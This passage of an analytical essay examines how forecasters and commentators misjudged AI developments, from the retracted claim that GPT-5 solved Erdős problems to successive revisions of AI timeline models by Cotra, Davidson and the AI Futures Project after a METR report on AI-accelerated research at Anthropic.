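The claim attracted attention because original proofs would have been strong evidence that AI systems can produce new ideas. People who expect AI to automate research soon and people who doubt it disagree on this point.

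After Bloom's correction, a forecaster whose estimate had risen from 20% to 71% because of Weil's post should have returned to about 20%, not dropped to 10%. Finding the old papers is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 could have written proofs of its own. But the correction is a good reason to trust the next such announcement from OpenAI less.

Olson (2025) went further in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a newspaper column published a few days later, and took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "ever fuzzier". An executive's careless post is weak evidence for that. The column also undervalued what GPT-5 had done, since the model had located solutions that Bloom had missed, and he knows these problems better than almost anyone.

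Within a few months, AI systems had helped to get about 100 of the same problems reclassified as solved, according to a web page started by the mathematician Terence Tao. Most of this help was again a kind of literature search, but in many cases the systems combined known theorems into a solution that nobody had written down. The results were seldom deep, as in the Gemini trial that Clark cites. By September 2026, an AI system had apparently solved a far more important problem, though nobody had yet validated the solution. The October claim was false, but people who took its failure as a sign of what AI would be unable to do in mathematics were soon wrong too.

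The episode caused OpenAI little harm beyond some embarrassment, because Bloom had defined the word the claim depended on and could check the claim at once.

### Cases that nobody remembers

All of these cases look clearer now than they did at the time. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once it is known, and Wohlstetter described how it affects people's view of the warnings before Pearl Harbor. Similarly, anyone who reads OpenAI's announcement of o1 today already knows which of its charts turned out to matter.

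Judging whether analysts should have acted on that chart requires counting similar charts that led nowhere. Suppose companies and universities published 200 striking charts in a year, and only four of them (2%) announced developments that proved important. If five developments proved important that year, those four charts would have announced most of them. Case histories of the five would therefore make striking charts seem worth taking seriously, because they would leave out the 196 charts that led nowhere.

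Choosing cases from memory also limits which kinds of error get into the sample. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* sorts published findings by whether they are valid and whether the field accepts them. Reasoning models and coding agents were real advances that most experts came to recognise. The Erdős claim was false, but many people briefly believed it. None of the four cases could be what the paper calls a loss, a valid result that the field still ignores, because somebody would have had to notice the result first.

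Known cases probably understate how long developments go unnoticed, because they include only those that analysts eventually noticed. Analysts took weeks or months to appreciate reasoning models and coding agents. A good idea from 2019 that nobody has picked up has been neglected for far longer, but its delay can't be included in the average until someone notices it. Horizon scanning is meant to shorten such delays, but its organisers also can't count the developments that never reached them.

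Biologists can measure neglect better because they have a list of human genes that doesn't depend on how much attention each gene has received. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that researchers still neglect highly promising genes that they could study with current methods. AI has no comparable list of possible ideas. The nearest substitute might be a random sample of old papers, including those with hardly any citations. Engineers could retry the proposed methods with today's models and chips, and the share that worked would give a first estimate of how much the field has overlooked. Asking experts to rate the papers would take less work, but they would tend to favour ideas that resemble those that succeeded later.

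The same selection affects which developments are recognized as overrated. The Erdős claim is recognized as overrated because Thomas Bloom could refute it within hours. Outsiders can't easily check a claim that rests on a company's confidential data, so if it is wrong, it may still be counted as a success for years.

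## How forecasters have revised their frameworks

Case histories picked from memory show how people misjudged single developments, but seldom how the same people corrected themselves over several years. Tracing those corrections requires a series of forecasts with the reasons for each change. One such series begins with a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and runs to the forecasts that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published in November 2026.

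A forecaster who gives a new date may have changed their approach a little or a lot. They may have changed only the date, perhaps because they distrust the calculation behind it, or they may have changed a parameter, which is an input such as the growth rate of computing power. A larger change is to replace the indicator, the measurement they use to judge how far AI still has to go. The largest is to change the framework itself by adding or removing a cause of progress.

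### Biological anchors

Cotra compared the computing power needed to train human-level AI with the computing power that developers would have each year. Nobody knew how much it would take, so she made several guesses from biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. She called these guesses biological anchors. For the supply, she used effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result therefore counts as much as twice as many chips. The forecast follows from a division:

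years to wait = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's median was about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that most of her reasoning held up. AI did improve mainly because companies built giant data centres, and her forecasts of their spending and the price of computing power were both close. She didn't account for companies letting training runs last longer. Her serious error was expecting the efficiency of algorithms to rise by only 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated that it tripled every year.

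Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020 (an invented figure), and computing power alone grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch estimates. If algorithmic efficiency also grows by 30% a year, reaching that level takes 18 years. If it triples every year, reaching that level takes less than 12.

Cotra's main source was a study of six image-recognition models. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computing power than AlexNet, a famous system from 2012, to do equally well. The computing power needed had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers can't optimise directly for a goal that nobody has reached. Later research found that the measured speed differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Her figure would therefore have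 been far too low even without the adjustment.

She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of the model. The example suggests that forecasters could divide their time better by varying each input over its plausible range before doing the research, then first studying the one that changes the date most.

The retrospective is less convincing about the anchors. It calls them a good match for AI's progress so far and the distance that still seems to remain, but nobody can check how much computing power human-level AI requires until it exists. The retrospective also judges Cotra's date to be about twenty years too late, but since human-level AI doesn't exist yet, this compares her forecast with today's forecasts, not with an outcome. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

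### A feedback loop

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's way of estimating the requirement but dropped her assumption that algorithms improve at a steady rate. In his model, AI helps to improve them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how he split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Each newly automated task adds to the research effort, which improves the software, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks.

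Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists' models of growth commonly express this as:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort × (software efficiency)^(−*β*)

If *β* is 1, a company that has doubled the efficiency of its software needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Automation speeds up progress only if it adds research effort faster than the required effort grows.

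AI Futures Project gives Davidson's median as 2040, while Astral Codex Ten gives 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 it gives for Cotra. When others put newer data on computing power and algorithms into Davidson's model, the median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Correcting the parameters therefore brought the date forward by about as much as adding the feedback loop had, which is a reason not to judge a forecast mainly by the sophistication of its framework.

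### Time horizons and later dates

*AI 2027* is named for the year the group considered most likely, not its median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing.

In December 2025 the group published a new model. Its stated reason for giving up brain comparisons was that benchmarks now offered better evidence of how much effective compute was needed. The model extends METR's time horizons until they reach a length at which AI could replace programmers, then works out the effective compute that this would take. It has two main milestones on the way to superintelligence:

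- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI company's programming. The company would sooner lay off its programmers than stop using AI for that work.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the company's best researcher in research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Human researchers are then no longer needed.

A straight extension of METR's trend would leave out several factors that could change its pace. Growth in chips, money and staff may slow, which would slow the trend. AI's help with research would speed it up. The trend would also speed up if each doubling became easier than the last, which the group expects because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon.

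The new model's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The group said that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Outsiders could easily miss this; the Japanese editor 一色 (Isshiki), for example, attributed the later dates mainly to shortages of power, data centres and chips.

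Two of the forecasters adjusted for the model's faults in different ways. The model produced a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder with Eli Lifland's parameters, but he moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo felt the milestone could not be more than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong, though his later forecasts moved back towards it.

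In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the model to eight parameters and got a similar date, with 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. So the late date did not depend on the model's complexity, though it could still depend on assumptions that both versions shared.

### New parameters and new indicators

The group's next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), kept the framework but changed some of its estimates. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. METR's revised tasks and several new models supported these changes. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

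The effect of each change is easiest to see with plain exponential growth. From 1.5 hours, the record that month, it takes 12 doublings to reach three working years of 2,000 hours each. At 5.5 months per doubling that is five and a half years, and at four months it is four. Lowering the requirement to one year saves only another six months. (The group's own dates are earlier, since its model also includes the effects that bend the trend up.)

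The shorter doubling time was based on measurements, but the lower requirement was based on Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6, a model whose results were also among the data for the doubling time. Using Opus 4.6 for both estimates isn't necessarily a mistake, because how fast AI improves and how far it has to go are different questions. But if METR's uncertain result for Opus 4.6 was too high and partly shaped his impression, both changes would be wrong in the same direction.

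By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how much the trend would steepen, which could change the forecast date a great deal. The group added two indicators to address these weaknesses.

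The first was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extended the trend in uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

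The uplift an Automated Coder would need is clearer than the time horizon it would need, but uplift is much harder to measure. Uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled every two months. But the first figure was a median among staff selected for heavy use of the company's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. The first figure is also so close to 1 that small changes to it matter. If it had been 1.5, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, which allowed for some of these problems and for some colleagues' view that growth was slower.

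The second new indicator was the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. It is also less clear how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight.

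All three indicators gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same person had guessed the parameters for all three. AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have favoured values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he chose his own values.

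| Median date for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Earlier dates did not always assume this, so part of the last change may come from defining the question more clearly.

A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* asked why the two forecasters' views were not converging, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Their median forecasts for the Automated Coder stayed about two years apart all year. Both men moved their forecasts earlier in response to the same news, which provided little evidence about whatever they disagreed on.

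### The surprise of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) so much that they published another update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, within a week. METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the gain. The group took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (METR's more exact figure was 1.9, and 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72.) In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

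This surprised even people who thought AI had doubled programmers' speed. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time in a research project. Doubling its speed makes the whole project 1.25 times as fast, and making it instantaneous makes the project only 1.67 times as fast. If METR is right and the 40% is realistic, AI must have been helping with more than programming.

The forecasters then asked what their existing model would predict if METR's figure were correct. The method works as follows:

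1. Draw a value for each uncertain parameter at random from its range.
2. Run the model with those values and record how much AI speeds up progress in each month.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Discard every run in which the speedup in November 2026 does not match 1.7.
5. Find the median date of a Superhuman AI Researcher among the remaining runs.

The result was February 2027. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, so it needed less further improvement.

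They then added a second condition, that the speedup in May 2026 had been 1.2. This made the forecast date later, even though it was further evidence of acceleration. Many runs that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May, so they were rising faster than runs that had started at 1.2. The second condition removed these steeper runs, and the remaining ones reached the milestone later.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
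|---|---|
| Model runs that match 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in coding uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extending what staff report about their own speed | Mid-2028 |

These methods overlap heavily because most of them use data from Anthropic. After weighing them, all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows AI down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

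Filtering the runs treats the speedup of 1.7 as certain, but METR had said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, of which AI's share would be a speedup of 1.24. A better method would keep all the runs and weight each one by how likely METR's report would be if that run were true. Suppose the report was five times as likely if the true speedup was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. A forecaster who had given a speedup that large a 4% chance should then raise it to 17%. To raise it to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely.

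Such a high ratio is hard to justify for a report whose most important evidence Anthropic had redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who by then worked at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence. But she wrote that some of the existing evidence, taken at face value, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

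The forecasters have a good answer to this objection, because they never fully trusted the model that produced the 4%. Such an improbable result is a reason to doubt the model. But it is equally a reason to rely less on the February 2027 date, which comes from filtered runs of the same model. Lifland and colleagues looked for problems in both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusions before they published.

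### Who should have moved earlier

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thought the change was in the right direction but overdue. OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He argued that anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' account should have made most of the change before the report came out. He said Anthropic had already reported a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, in a technical document for Claude Opus 5.5.

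Mowshowitz is right that the evidence from the last six weeks was already public, and forecasters who waited for METR before counting any of it moved too late. His case is weaker for the months before that. In August, Anthropic's public wording was compatible with anything from a small speedup to just under a twofold one. Company leaders had also announced dramatic progress before, often too early. METR's staff had expected little acceleration, so their confirmation added evidence that another statement from Anthropic would not have. Judging whether Mowshowitz read the evidence better would require a probability he published before November, to compare with the group's 4%.

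He also thought some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so he was less confident of that date than the forecasters he criticised for being late.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had been revising his views with each round of new models. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered his probability for the shortest timelines. Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, which might have produced a large jump in ability but had not. GPT-5 improved on its predecessors, but by less than the fastest forecasts required.

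Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies the same reasoning in the other direction. It treats the better-than-expected performance of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 as weak evidence, because some models will always be above the trend. Opus 4.6 then also did better than expected, even after allowing for the first surprise. Demonstrations of AI completing software projects that would take people months or years added to the case for faster progress.

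This way of updating keeps forecasters from treating every impressive release as a reason for earlier dates, but it didn't prevent the error of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. A forecaster who follows public models closely can still misjudge how much a company gains from using AI, particularly when its best models are internal.

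### New predictions or absorbed misses

By Lakatos's test, a revision earns credit only if it makes a new prediction that proves correct. Since Davidson, the central claim of this line of work, its "hard core" in Lakatos's terms, has been that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do all of that research. The dates, growth rates and indicators are auxiliary assumptions, which can be revised without giving up the central claim.

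| Revision | Level of change | New prediction | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Framework | Partial automation speeds up research | Supported, if METR is right |
| December 2025 | Indicator, and the strength of the feedback | Less speedup before coding is fully automated | Looks too low, if METR is right |
| April 2026 | Parameters | Time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months | First new record was higher still |
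| August 2026 | Indicators | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November | Looks wrong, if METR is right |
| November 2026 | Number | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Open |

Davidson's revision does best. When he published it, language models could do little research, and an analyst who attributed progress only to computing power would not have expected AI to contribute so much to it. But the evidence for his revision comes from one company and from a report that outsiders can't fully check. Other causes could also explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR believes.

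The April 2026 revision mostly corrected for coding progress that had been faster than the forecasters expected, but it also implied that time horizons would keep growing quickly. Five weeks later, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview roughly doubled the record. That was faster growth than either the old or the new doubling time implied, though the new one was closer. A single model is too noisy a test to show much more.

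In August the group recorded a probability of 4%, which proved to be a poor forecast within three months. It was still more useful than a forecast compatible with any speedup, though Lakatos would not count it as a success. Because the number was on record, everyone could see in November that the model had failed and by how much.

AI's contribution to research had earlier been one of the group's worst overestimates. After the group graded *AI 2027* in February 2026, Second Thoughts pointed out that by the group's own estimate this contribution was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Nine months later, the group put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that reversal must be real if METR is right, but part may come from how hard AI's contribution is to measure, since the group had already cut its starting estimate once.

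Ramez Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google mainly concerns time horizons, which the group had already made less central in August, so it conflicts with the November forecast less than it seems to. Naam wants forecasters to replace benchmark trends with data from actual use, and using uplift and revenue is a step in that direction. His data still matter for the 2027 date, because a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to complete long research projects unaided. If AI systems still succeed only on real tasks that take a few minutes through much of 2027, the group could not attribute that to a flaw in METR's benchmark.

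So far, the November revision has only adjusted for a forecast that was wrong. The group could make the revision testable sooner by publishing the speedup it expects in May 2027. If AI's contribution rose from 0.2 to 0.7 times the old rate of progress in the six months to November, the speedup in November was 1.7. If the contribution grows by the same factor over the next six months, the speedup in May will be about 3.5. If it grows by the same amount, 0.5, the speedup will be 2.2. METR's present methods might not reliably distinguish between these two results, but a speedup still near 1.7 would be evidence against both projections.

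The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but companies paused training several times in 2026. The group would have to decide in advance how long a pause must last to excuse a missed date.
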